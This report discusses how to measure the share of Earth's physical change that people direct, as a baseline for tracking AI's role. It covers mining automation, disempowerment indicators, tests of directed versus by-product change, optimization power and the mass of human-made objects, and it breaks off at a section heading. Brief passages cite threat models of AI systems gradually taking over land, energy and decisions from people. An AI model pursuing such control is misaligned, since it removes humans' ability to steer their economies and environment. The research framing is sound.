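# Measuring how much of Earth's physical change is directed by humans, as a baseline for AI

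## The question and the basic terms

Human activity reshapes the Earth's surface on a scale that rivals natural processes, and scientists can now measure much of it. In *Delineating the technosphere*, Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025) estimate that the buildings, roads, machines and other objects that people have made and still use weigh about a trillion tonnes. They also estimate that machines move roughly 320 billion tonnes of rock and soil a year, apparently about ten times as much as rivers, glaciers, wind and other natural processes. Until recently there was little reason to ask who chose these changes, because only people could. AI systems now make some of the choices. Measuring how much physical change people direct would give a baseline, a starting value for judging how far these choices have shifted from people to AI.

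Open-pit mining offers a simple case. Freeport-McMoRan has converted haul trucks at its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona to run without drivers. According to the trade publication Skillings, all 33 driverless trucks had been running since August 2025, while seven trucks with drivers kept working in a separate area. Suppose software then takes over assigning trucks to shovels and choosing their routes, and later draws up the digging plan, deciding where to blast next, how deep to go, and what to leave as waste. This is plausible, since Pitts, in the same publication, expects the next phase of mine automation to combine haulage and mine planning in one operating system.

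Suppose too that the mine moves the same tonnage throughout. Measuring the hole and the heap would not reveal any difference between the stages. But at the start people chose where nearly every load went, and by the end they may choose only to have a mine and how much copper it should sell. How much of the planet's physical change do people direct, and what measurement could show that AI systems had come to direct more of it?

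Assuming constant tonnage is a simplification. Skillings reports an 18% rise in ore throughput at BHP's Jimblebar mine after automation, and productivity gains of about 20% in parts of Rio Tinto's driverless fleet in the Pilbara region of Australia. But bigger trucks could just as easily produce a rise of that size, and the rise doesn't measure how much of the decision-making has moved from people to machines.

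### Why a baseline is wanted

The demand for measures of human influence comes largely from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, which gives people leverage even when they are not trying to use it. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply weakens both. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because each firm or ministry that hands over a task is responding to competition, and the damage appears only when many such decisions add up. The paper therefore puts detecting and quantifying the loss of human influence first among its four kinds of remedy.

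They suggest indicators for each system:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP (as a category separate from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
- **Culture:** the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from humans, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems have become.
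- **State:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the part AI plays in courts, policy and security forces.

Some older economic measures already have a baseline. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. AI's share of GDP has no such history. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, made a first estimate by imagining all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services back to it. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it buys. For the United States in 2025, they added about $110 billion of computing for AI research and training to $164 billion of AI services, then subtracted some $23 billion for power and staff to get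 roughly $250 billion, which is close to the revenue of the country's scheduled passenger airlines.

These social measures count money, decisions, texts and laws, but the question about the mine concerns rock. One good reason to want physical measures as well is that tonnes don't need a price index, and the AI GDP estimate shows how much a price adjustment can matter. In current dollars, Korinek and McKelvey's total grew by 145% in 2025. After they adjusted for the falling price of AI output of a given quality, it grew by more than 2,600% for the same machines.

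Another reason is that the worst outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe are partly physical. They think AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or that almost all economic activity might end up serving AI operations such as vast computing infrastructure. A rise in the land and energy that AI systems control would be direct evidence of that, regardless of GDP.

It also helps to measure the baseline early. In 2025 Caltech described work by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute of Science and colleagues, who reconstructed the total mass of mammals since 1850. Wild mammals, on land and at sea, fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while people and their domesticated animals grew to about 1.1 billion tonnes. Greenspoon went back that far because of "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people take the conditions they grew up with as normal and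 so underestimate slow change. Similarly, people who have only known mines planned by software could have little sense of how much their grandparents decided.

Physical measures do not capture how much a change matters, though. A tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of computer chips, and a court ruling that alters millions of lives may move no material. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises another objection, which it applies to most proposals in this area. Counting how much people use AI does not separate uses that give them power from uses that take it away. The same problem affects physical measures. An owner who lets software plan the digging of a pit, and can stop it at any time, has arguably gained control over the pit, but a count of AI-directed tonnes would still include it. So even a clear result in tonnes would not, on its own, show that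 people had lost power.

Humans and AI systems will probably move material together before AI systems move it alone. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before competition from AI agents working alone. Measuring the material such a team moves requires an attribution rule, which is a stated procedure for dividing credit for a change between humans and AI systems.

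### Stocks, flows and units

Physical measures are either stocks or flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the tonnes of concrete now standing. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the tonnes of concrete that builders pour in a year. Skillings reports that mining companies using Komatsu's driverless trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes since 2008. To compare this running total with a yearly figure, one has to divide it by about 18 years, which gives an average of about 0.6 billion tonnes a year.

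The distinction between stocks and flows matters most for a crossover, the date when one measured quantity overtakes another. Galbraith and colleagues found that the technosphere, their term for everything people have made and still use, has grown by more than 3% a year since 1900 and doubles about every 20 years. If AI systems chose every new building and road from tomorrow, the crossover would come at once when measured as a flow, but would take about 20 years when measured as a stock, because the new mass would have to equal the old. It would come somewhat sooner if demolition cleared old structures along the way.

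A convenient unit of mass here is the gigatonne (Gt), which is a billion tonnes, or the mass of a cubic kilometre of water. The technosphere has a mass of about one teratonne (Tt), or a thousand gigatonnes.

Living things hold so much water that their mass depends heavily on whether the water is counted. Wet mass is an organism's live weight, and dry mass is what remains without the water. Galbraith and colleagues cite a dry mass of roughly 1,100 Gt for all life on Earth, which human-made mass has probably passed. The two totals are close enough that counting the water in living things would change which is larger. Caltech's figure of 1.1 billion tonnes for people and domesticated animals is wet mass, so it can't be compared with the 1,100 Gt until it is converted to dry mass.

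Power is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, so "watts per year" is not an amount of energy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, which adds up to around 175,000 terawatt-hours of energy over a year.

Plants convert energy too. Net primary production (NPP) is the organic matter that plants make in a year, minus what they use in respiration. Ecologists usually give it in tonnes of carbon or dry matter, but Galbraith and colleagues express it as power, and by their figures the 20 TW of human energy use is roughly half the above-ground NPP of all land plants. People also take part of that plant growth directly, by harvesting it or by building and farming where other plants would have grown.

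### What the candidate measures look like

The easiest place to start for most of these quantities is the Human Impacts Database, which Chure, Banks and colleagues built as a reference handbook (*Anthroponumbers.org*, 2022). It holds more than 300 entries under five headings: land, water, energy, flora and fauna, and atmospheric and biogeochemical cycles. The curators check the source and method behind each figure and try to give units that a lay reader can understand. For instance, they express world power use of 18 TW as about 23 light bulbs of 100 watts each, burning day and night, for every person alive.

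In their supplement, Chure and colleagues put an equals sign before a figure that has a known margin of error or several agreeing sources, and a "greater than" sign before a lower bound. An "approximately" sign may mean no more than that they believe the number is off by less than a factor of ten. That is precise enough for a first comparison, and the table below gives one rough size for each measure.

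| Measure | Kind | Rough size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made objects in use | Stock | 1,000 Gt | Galbraith and colleagues |
| People and domesticated animals, live weight | Stock | 1 Gt | Caltech |
| Farmland, including pasture | Stock (area) | 50 million km² | Chure and colleagues |
| Rock and soil that machines move | Flow | 300 Gt a year | Galbraith and colleagues |
| Concrete production | Flow | 25 Gt a year | Chure and colleagues |
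| Carbon dioxide emissions | Flow | 40 Gt a year | Chure and colleagues |
| Energy use | Flow | 20 TW | Chure and colleagues |

Some of the newer figures come from older measurements. Galbraith and colleagues took their 320 Gt of moved rock and soil from a 2018 study by Cooper and colleagues, and the database's entries on construction and coal mining draw on the same study.

The larger difficulty is that every row records human-caused change, meaning change that would not have happened without human activity. Change is directed only if some agent selected it, or something very like it, over the alternatives. Builders choose to use concrete, but hardly anyone wants the 42.5 Gt of carbon dioxide that human activity released in 2018 as a by-product of producing energy and cement and clearing land. The database's figures on moved earth also mix the two kinds of change. They include more than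 140 Gt a year of digging for construction, as well as the 12 to 24 Gt of soil that farming loses to erosion, which farmers did not choose to lose. Each database entry has fields for the year, method, source and curator's name, but no field for who decided on the change.

The list of measures is still growing. The Caltech announcement also covered a new one, "biomass movement", which multiplies the mass of a species by the distance it travels in a year. Human biomass movement is 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined, and about 65% of it is travel by car or motorbike. Such travel may be the clearest case of directed change when a person is driving, but in a self-driving car the passenger chooses only the destination.

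### Existing indexes

No published index appears to separate the physical change that people direct from the change that AI systems direct. Marshall (2026) warned in TIME in December 2026, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that the world was nearing a point at which key decisions could pass from humans to machines. But Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, found no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making of any kind.

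Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics of their own, based on the idea of a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. The metrics measure how such coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are and who belongs to them. If a digging plan at the mine goes ahead once a planner and the site manager both sign, the minimal coalition is those two people. If the planning software can issue the plan alone, the software is the only member. Moon and Boudreaux also allow for less direct influence, where the manager still signs but the software decides which plans the manager sees. These metrics come closer than anything else to recording who chose, but using them to measure physical change would also require weighting each decision by the material it moved.

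Other trackers are less relevant to this question. The dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* covers economic, cultural and social systems. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, repeated every two months, that includes questions on whether AI agents act without human oversight. *The AI Power Disparity Index* concerns the balance of power among those who build, use and are subject to AI. Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) is a cruder composite of scores for factors such as what AI does on its own, how much people rely on it, and money and computing power. It stood at 40.5 out of 100 and projected that human control would end in December 2031. That date is a weak forecast, because it was a month later than in the previous issue even though the score had risen, which supposedly means the danger had grown. None of the index's headline components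 is a physical quantity.

Research on AI and the environment does measure physical quantities, but mostly those in the AI footprint, which is the energy and materials used to build and run AI systems. The footprint includes a data centre's electricity use, but not a copper pit that software in the data centre has planned. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being (2026)* found that research on AI's wider effects on how much people make and consume was still largely conceptual, with no robust estimates of the rebound effects that follow when AI makes things cheaper.

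The gap exists partly because different researchers study physical change and AI's influence. Chure and colleagues include a figure in their database only if it reflects an effect on some natural process, so they leave out, for example, the share of a country's GDP that comes from fossil-fuel exports. Researchers who track AI's influence mostly start from the economy, culture and the state, and don't count tonnes of material. Neither group would fully capture the software-planned mine. Chure and colleagues would record the same tonnage as before, and the researchers tracking AI might record a software purchase.

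## Deciding which changes count as directed

Changes to the Earth's surface fall into three classes. Natural changes would have happened without people, as when a river carries silt to its delta. Unwanted human-caused changes are by-products of something else people were doing. Global warming is the largest example, and others include most of the recent extinctions and the heaps of broken rock, or spoil, that mines leave behind. Directed changes are those that an agent selected over the alternatives, as when a highway department selects the route of a road or a farmer selects wheat over barley or pasture. The definition also covers changes very similar to the one selected, because a farmer doesn't select the position of each stalk.

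A test has to apply to one particular change at a time, because changes of the same kind can belong to different classes. Sailors and their animals drove the dodo to extinction without meaning to, while health workers eradicated smallpox deliberately. One activity can also produce changes of different classes, as when ploughing yields a wheat crop and sends soil into the nearest stream.

### The counterfactual test

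An outcome can depend on an agent's goals without being directed by the agent, so it isn't enough to test whether the outcome would differ if the agent had different goals. The road passes this test, because a department that cared more about an old wood would have routed it elsewhere. Global warming also passes, because people would have released far less carbon dioxide if they had not wanted electricity, cars and cement, but hardly anyone burns coal in order to warm the planet.

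*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it blocks the water only by accident.

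Kenton and colleagues propose a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or influences it only incidentally, based on whether the system would adapt if its actions had a different effect. The test extends easily to physical changes. If an agent would stop or cut back once it knew that its action no longer produced a change, it was acting partly to produce that change, and the change is directed. If the agent would carry on as before, the change was a by-product that it ignored. If it would do more, the change was a drawback that had been holding it back.

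If burning coal released no carbon dioxide, power companies would burn at least as much of it, and companies that pay a carbon tax would probably burn more. The warming is therefore a by-product. The cut in emissions under a carbon tax is directed, because companies emit less on purpose, to lower their tax bill.

A copper mine makes two changes when it digs up waste rock: it removes the rock from the pit and piles it in a heap. The removal is directed, even though nobody wants the rock, because it is a means of reaching the copper. If removing the rock no longer uncovered any ore, the mine would stop. The heap is a by-product, because the mine would carry on, and more cheaply, if the rock vanished after the trucks had carried it out of the pit. A measure of the rock that mines move each year therefore records mostly directed change, while a measure of the rock they have piled up records a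 by-product, although the tonnes are the same.

### Turning the test into a procedure

Kenton and colleagues also make the test formal. They represent a system as a causal diagram, whose arrows show which variables influence which, and add a second layer of variables for the rules by which each variable responds to the others. Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but it slips on ice and goes the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time.

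An experimenter changes one rule at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left, which shows that its choices depend on where the cheese usually is. The mouse would also respond to a change in the ice. But if it gets cheese regardless of where it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese, which it values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram if, among other assumptions, agents always make the best choice available to them.

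Whether a system passes the test depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat alone fails, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system, whose behaviour no longer adapts. Mine-planning software might still pass by itself if it would draw up a new plan on reading that the ore lay elsewhere.

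The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. The procedure also merges a human and a robot into one agent when they share a goal, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to divide credit between people and AI.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a number. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to credit a system with goals when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

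The method starts with a decision and a target that the decision might serve. One then works out how a system pursuing that target would behave at each level of skill, assuming as little else about it as possible. This means taking, for each average score the system could achieve, the most random behaviour that achieves it. One then picks the level of skill that best predicts what the system actually does. The measure is how much better this prediction is than a blind guess.

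For a choice between two options, where a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the measure works out as

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. Dividing by ln 2 converts these scores to bits, giving about 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse and 1 bit for the mouse that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance, to distinguish avoiding from seeking.

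They also tried the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three. If many ways of behaving would have succeeded, success is weaker evidence that anyone was trying. Two crews who tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain and meet in the middle therefore give much stronger evidence of a goal than a truck that tips rock somewhere on a wide plain.

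One of their theorems makes classification easier. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if a digging plan affects a company's profits only through the shape of the pit, the plan is at least as directed at the pit as at the profits, so we don't need to trace what the company wants the money for.

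The measure has severe limits outside simulations. MacDermott and colleagues cannot compute it from observation alone, because they need to run different behaviours in the same environment and compare the results, which nobody can do with a national road network. The score also depends heavily on the choice of target. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the top score for aiming at its own actions, so a river would look perfectly aimed at the course it follows. A system can also score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. The title of a later paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), expresses a similar doubt.

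### Optimization power

Another approach starts from the result, without any experiment on the agent. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target someone has hit. This requires a ranking of outcomes by the agent's preferences and some way of counting the possible outcomes. The optimization power, in bits, is then

−log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes).

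An outcome scores at least one bit if it is in the better half of the possibilities, and about 20 bits if only one possibility in a million is at least as good.

Suppose a bricklayer wants ten different bricks in one exact order. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, and only one is right, so success scores log₂(3,628,800), or about 22 bits of optimization power. Now suppose a truck tips out a thousand tonnes of spoil. The stones could lie in vastly more arrangements than the bricks, but the mine manager would be equally happy with almost any of them, so the fraction of acceptable arrangements is close to one and the score is close to zero. If the ten bricks weigh 30 kilograms in total, the heap has more than 30,000 times their mass, but it scores far lower.

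If the manager wants the heap on a particular one of 16 equally available sites, its position there scores four bits, whether the heap weighs a thousand tonnes or a million. Optimization power, measured in bits, can therefore vary independently of mass, because it depends on how selective a choice was and not on how many tonnes of material the choice affected.

Crediting an agent with a goal is worthwhile only when the goal and the agent's power together give a shorter description of events than a list of them. Without this rule, we could claim that the manager wanted the exact arrangement of stones that came out of the truck, and the heap would count as an extremely improbable achievement. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with a coin that lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 flips. A mind might have wanted that sequence, but describing the wish takes as much information as describing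 the flips, so supposing such a mind explains nothing.

If a developer builds a thousand houses from one plan, it is also unclear whether to count the skill of the plan once or a thousand times. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to find good moves in every game. A strict measure of optimization power includes every game, so it would also include every house. People judging how impressive the work was would tend to count the program or the plan once.

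Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems, and offers it as an ideal to compare rougher methods against. A reader commenting on the post objected that the figure depends on the size of the problem more than on anything else. The objection is fair, because a bricklayer who lays twenty different bricks in order scores about 61 bits, almost three times the score for laying ten, with no more skill.

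### Systems that converge on a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) identifies optimizing systems without relying on stated preferences. It defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The example closest to this report's question is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint.

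Yudkowsky judges an end state by how improbable it is, whereas Flint judges a process by how well it recovers from disturbance. By Flint's criterion, billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify either, because it only holds in water that is already there, and a drop moved outside would not return.

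People can observe recovery without knowing anyone's wishes. After a flood washes out a road, a crew usually rebuilds it along nearly the same route. When a spoil heap slumps, the mine's operators usually leave it alone unless the slump is dangerous or in the way. If some natural process removed a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, nobody would work to put it back. These outcomes are consistent with the counterfactual test.

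But the definition also includes things that nobody directs. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one, and so does a tree growing towards its full size. By the same reasoning, rain running down to a lake would count. So convergence alone can't separate directed change from natural change.

A better criterion is a property that Flint calls retargetability. If a robot is moving a ball to some spot, a tiny change to the robot's memory will make it move the ball somewhere else. No comparably small change to the valley will make the ball roll to a different place. Trees are in between, because making a tree grow leaves of another shape would take an edit to the DNA in all of its cells. Roads are highly retargetable, because redrawing one line on a plan can shift thousands of tonnes of gravel, whereas shifting a river usually requires someone to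 move earth.

Retargetability comes close to what "selected over the alternatives" means in physical terms, but it does not identify who did the selecting. Kenton and colleagues object that changing almost any part of a system will change its results, so retargetability does not identify the decisions. Flint rejects the search for a single responsible part. A person needs a working liver to earn money, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" makes as little sense as asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Flint's view may be good physics, but an account of who directs change has to name an agent.

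### Why neither measure works for a whole planet

Even for ten bricks, the same wall can score different numbers of bits, depending on what one counts as a different outcome. If every brick has to be in a particular place, the wall scores 22 bits. If the bricklayer cares only about the pattern made by five red bricks and five white ones, there are 252 patterns, and the right one scores 8 bits. If every brick has to be in a particular place and also the right way up, the score is about 32 bits.

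The score also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposed measures that compare results with a default, which can be what one expects if nobody acts. If nobody digs, the chance that a thousand tonnes of rock will move off the ore is practically nil, so clearing it scores an enormous number of bits. The earlier score of almost zero came from comparing the heap with other heaps. Both scores are correct, and they match the counterfactual test, because people selected the removal of the rock but not the shape of the heap.

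For a planet, the result depends mostly on these choices. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If each square kilometre could have any of ten uses, and only the present map were acceptable, the score would be about 500 million bits. With squares a hundred metres across, it would be about 50 billion bits, with no change on the ground. Both totals also assume that someone has ranked the possible maps. The world's eight billion people would rank them differently. For example, the builder of a road and the family living beside it may disagree about whether it improved anything.

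Flint's definition avoids the ranking but still relies on counting, because the target has to be small compared with the range of starting points, and its measured size depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The result also depends on which disturbances one tries, since builders will replace a missing wall but not a missing blueprint. Nobody can run such tests on the whole Earth. Optimization power and convergence are therefore useful for classifying particular changes but cannot give a planetary total.

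### Whether natural selection counts

Natural selection is hard to classify. An eye is an extremely improbable arrangement of matter. If we treat reproductive success as a preference, an eye scores very high in optimization power, much higher than most human-built walls.

Natural selection also seems to pass the counterfactual test if we include enough of the process. Suppose long beaks stopped helping birds reach food. No single bird would grow a shorter beak, but the population might evolve shorter ones over many generations. Similarly, the thermostat adapts only if its designers are part of the system.

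Flint distinguishes natural selection from the growth of a single tree. Natural selection explains how trees that grow this way came to exist, but it is not a part of the tree that drives its growth. The tree cannot be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

The products of natural selection should count as natural by definition. If natural selection counted as an agent, most of the living world, including nearly every forest and coral reef, would be classed as directed change. Natural selection can be excluded even if it optimizes, because the purpose of the count is to compare choices by people with choices by AI systems. A wheat field still counts as directed because a farmer chose wheat for that field, even though natural selection shaped much of the plant long before people began breeding it.

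### The objection that nobody is steering

So far the argument has assumed that people choose at least some of the changes they cause. Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer at Duke University, challenges the assumption. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, argues that people were essential to creating large-scale technology, but that it now runs according to its own, partly independent dynamics. Haff sums these up in six rules:

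- Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts.
- Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
- A person cannot control a system that has more possible behaviours than the person has.
- A person can interact directly only with systems of about human size.
- Most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
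- The technosphere must provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and function.

On this view, people are parts of the technosphere, along with crops, farm animals, governments and machines. In *the anthropocene illusion*, on his blog, Haff puts people in the same category as hammers and washing machines for the purpose of analysis, and predicts that readers will resist this. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) goes further, describing the technosphere as undesigned and autonomous, and as having agency. It grew piecemeal and has worked for years without anyone understanding the whole, so Haff infers that it can behave in more ways than its would-be controllers know about or could regulate.

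If this is right, changes counted as human-directed might only appear to be directed by humans. A highway engineer would be like a cell in a growing tree, carrying out a local step in a process that the engineer did not choose.

Donges and colleagues replied in 2017 that Haff had taken an extreme position that left people very little agency in the Earth system. Galbraith and colleagues define the technosphere to include only non-living matter, which keeps living people in the biosphere and leaves out institutions, customs and other social processes. One reason they give for this boundary is the independence of human agency, which Donges and colleagues had raised.

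The same definition leaves out waste, mine rubble and cropland soil, which Galbraith and colleagues assign to other parts of the Earth system. It covers only objects still in use, so a fortress stops counting when it is abandoned but can count again if it becomes a museum. Their technosphere is therefore closer to a stock of directed change than one that includes all disturbed soil, and its mass is much smaller.

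A definition cannot prove that people steer anything, though. Galbraith and colleagues accept that no definition of the technosphere is the correct one, and they describe society and the technosphere as strongly coupled. Their boundary leaves open whether people steer the technosphere, while Haff's puts people inside the system, which makes it harder to ask how much they control it. Haff defends the detached view by arguing that physical necessity limits which aims people can achieve.

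Haff's rule about control also applies less widely than it seems to. It is plausible for controlling everything a system does, but people seldom need that much control. A thermostat with two settings can hold a house's temperature steady even though the house could be in countless different states. A government can likewise keep a motorway out of a valley without controlling, or even understanding, the national economy.

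The agency that Haff attributes to the technosphere also differs from the agency in the counterfactual test. Haff holds that every system has the purpose of ensuring its own survival, and that this implies neither consciousness nor intention. Because every system has this purpose, it can't be used to separate directed changes, such as a road, from undirected ones, such as a river delta.

Haff's objection is much stronger against totals. No one chose the total length of the world's roads, even though people chose the route of nearly every major one. If one planner had wanted fewer roads, the total would hardly have changed. Haff does not deny that intentions matter, and the blog post *three revolutions* calls them critical while treating people as one of many things that shaped the modern world. That seems right about most planetary totals, but there are exceptions. In the Montreal Protocol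 of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and after they tightened the agreement, production of the main ones fell almost to nothing. So whether anyone directs a total has to be decided case by case, even when people direct each of its parts.

### A procedure for classifying a change

The following steps combine the counterfactual test with the parts of the other approaches that work outside a simulation.

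1. Describe the change by its place, period and quantity, and list the realistic alternatives. "The road between these two towns" is specific enough, but "roads" is not.
2. Judge whether the change would have happened without human activity. If it would, class it as natural.
3. Imagine that the action no longer had this effect and that the agent knew. If the agent would have carried on as before or done more, class the change as a by-product.
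4. If the agent would have stopped or cut back, check that some person, organisation or AI system could have chosen differently at the scale of the change. If so, class it as directed. If not, go back to the first step and classify its parts separately.
5. Where nobody recorded a reason, look at what people do after a disturbance. Rebuilding to the same design is evidence of direction, and leaving the damage alone is weak evidence against it.
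6. For a directed change, write down exactly what the agent selected, such as "remove this rock" or "put the heap on this site". An attribution rule can then divide the credit between people and AI systems.

The table applies the procedure to the main examples.

| Change | If the action no longer had this effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Silt building up in an undisturbed delta | No agent acted | Natural |
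| A new road between two towns | The department would not build | Directed |
| A field of wheat | The farmer would not sow | Directed |
| Soil washing off the field | The farmer would sow as before | By-product |
| Carbon dioxide from a power station | The company would burn as much coal or more | By-product |
| Rock leaving the top of an ore body | The mine would stop digging | Directed |
| The spoil heap beside the pit | The mine would carry on more cheaply | By-product |
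| The length of all the world's roads | No agent chose at this scale | Classify each road |

Some changes will still be hard to classify. If trees return to a field because the farmer could no longer make a living and left, the regrowth is a by-product. But if a conservation trust buys the field next door so that trees will return, the regrowth there is directed, even if nobody plants any. The two fields would look the same in satellite images, so the procedure needs evidence of people's reasons as well as evidence about the land. Where the reasons are unknown, the change is best recorded as "unknown", with its tonnes or hectares listed separately so that they do not inflate either class.

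## Weighing what humans have made

A baseline for the whole planet needs totals, and the easiest to picture is the mass of everything people have built and still use. Nearly all of it counts as directed change because people intended to make it, as when a builder pours concrete to make a floor. The best-known estimate is from Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*. They compared the mass of these objects with the mass of all life for each year since 1900, and found that human-made mass caught up in about 2020.

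### The definition

Elhacham and colleagues define anthropogenic mass as the mass of solid, non-living objects that people have made and have not yet demolished or taken out of service. They sort it into concrete, aggregates (the sand and gravel under roads and buildings), bricks, asphalt, metals, and a final group of wood, glass and plastic. These groups cover more than 98% of the materials people use, by mass.

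A plank in a house counts as human-made, but a tree in a plantation counts as life, as do people, cattle and wheat. The researchers count an abandoned factory as waste, which they total separately and which includes the contents of landfills. They don't count rock and soil that people dig up but don't intend to use. This rule excludes the spoil heap beside a mine, which is a by-product, but it also ignores the hole, which the mining company dug on purpose.

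### Adding up two centuries of materials

Nobody can put the world's buildings on a scale. Elhacham and colleagues took their figures from material-flow accounts, in which researchers track what economies extract, trade, use and discard. Krausmann and colleagues published these accounts in 2018, and they work like a bank balance:

stock this year = stock last year + material built in − material taken out.

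Researchers use production and trade statistics to work out how much material is built in. The amount taken out is harder to observe, so they estimate it from assumed lifetimes. If they assume that a brick house lasts 80 years, most of the bricks laid in 1900 drop out of the estimated stock around 1980, whether or not the houses are still standing.

The balance starts from a stock of about 35 Gt in 1900, which comes from adding up the flows since 1820 and treating the stock in 1820 as zero. The 1820 stock was not actually zero, but it weighed very little compared with what came later. The stock grew from 35 Gt, about 3% of the mass of life at the time, to about 1.1 Tt in 2020. Growth peaked at over 5% a year after the Second World War. Concrete overtook brick in the mid-1950s, and asphalt became a major road material from the 1960s.

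The accounts stop in 2015. For every later year, including 2020, Elhacham and colleagues assumed that the stock kept growing at the rate of the last five years on record. They estimate the recent increase at 30 Gt a year, or about 74 kilograms a week per person.

### Weighing life

Plants make up about 90% of living mass, so most of the work of estimating it went into plants. Elhacham and colleagues started from an estimate of about 450 Gt of carbon in 2010, the mean of seven world maps that draw on forest inventories or satellite measurements. To trace the change between 1990 and 2017, they averaged the inventory and satellite data with the results of 15 computer models of how vegetation responds to climate, carbon dioxide and land use. For the years before 1990 they had only the models, which they scaled to fit the 1990 figure. They assumed that the mass of microbes, fungi and animals had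 not changed since 1900, because they had no better estimate.

Carbon is only part of a plant's dry mass, so multiplying the 450 Gt of carbon in plants by 2.25 gives their total dry mass, about 1,010 Gt. The rest of life brings the total to roughly 1,100 Gt, of which animals make up only about 4 Gt. All the plastic in use or thrown away weighs about 8 Gt.

In these figures, living mass has hardly changed in recent years, although some studies find that land is absorbing more carbon than it releases. In their supplement, Elhacham and colleagues examine one such study, by Pan and colleagues, which reported that the world's forests take up about 1 Gt of carbon a year. Its data show the carbon in living forest falling slightly, from 367 Gt in 1990 to 363 Gt in 2007. The gain appears only when one includes the carbon that remains, mostly in the soil, on land that has lost its trees.

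Since farming began, people have roughly halved the mass of plants, from about 2 Tt to 1 Tt. If plants still had their earlier mass, human-made objects would weigh only about half as much as living things. Clearing vegetation, as well as building, therefore contributed a good deal to the crossover in 2020.

### The error in the date

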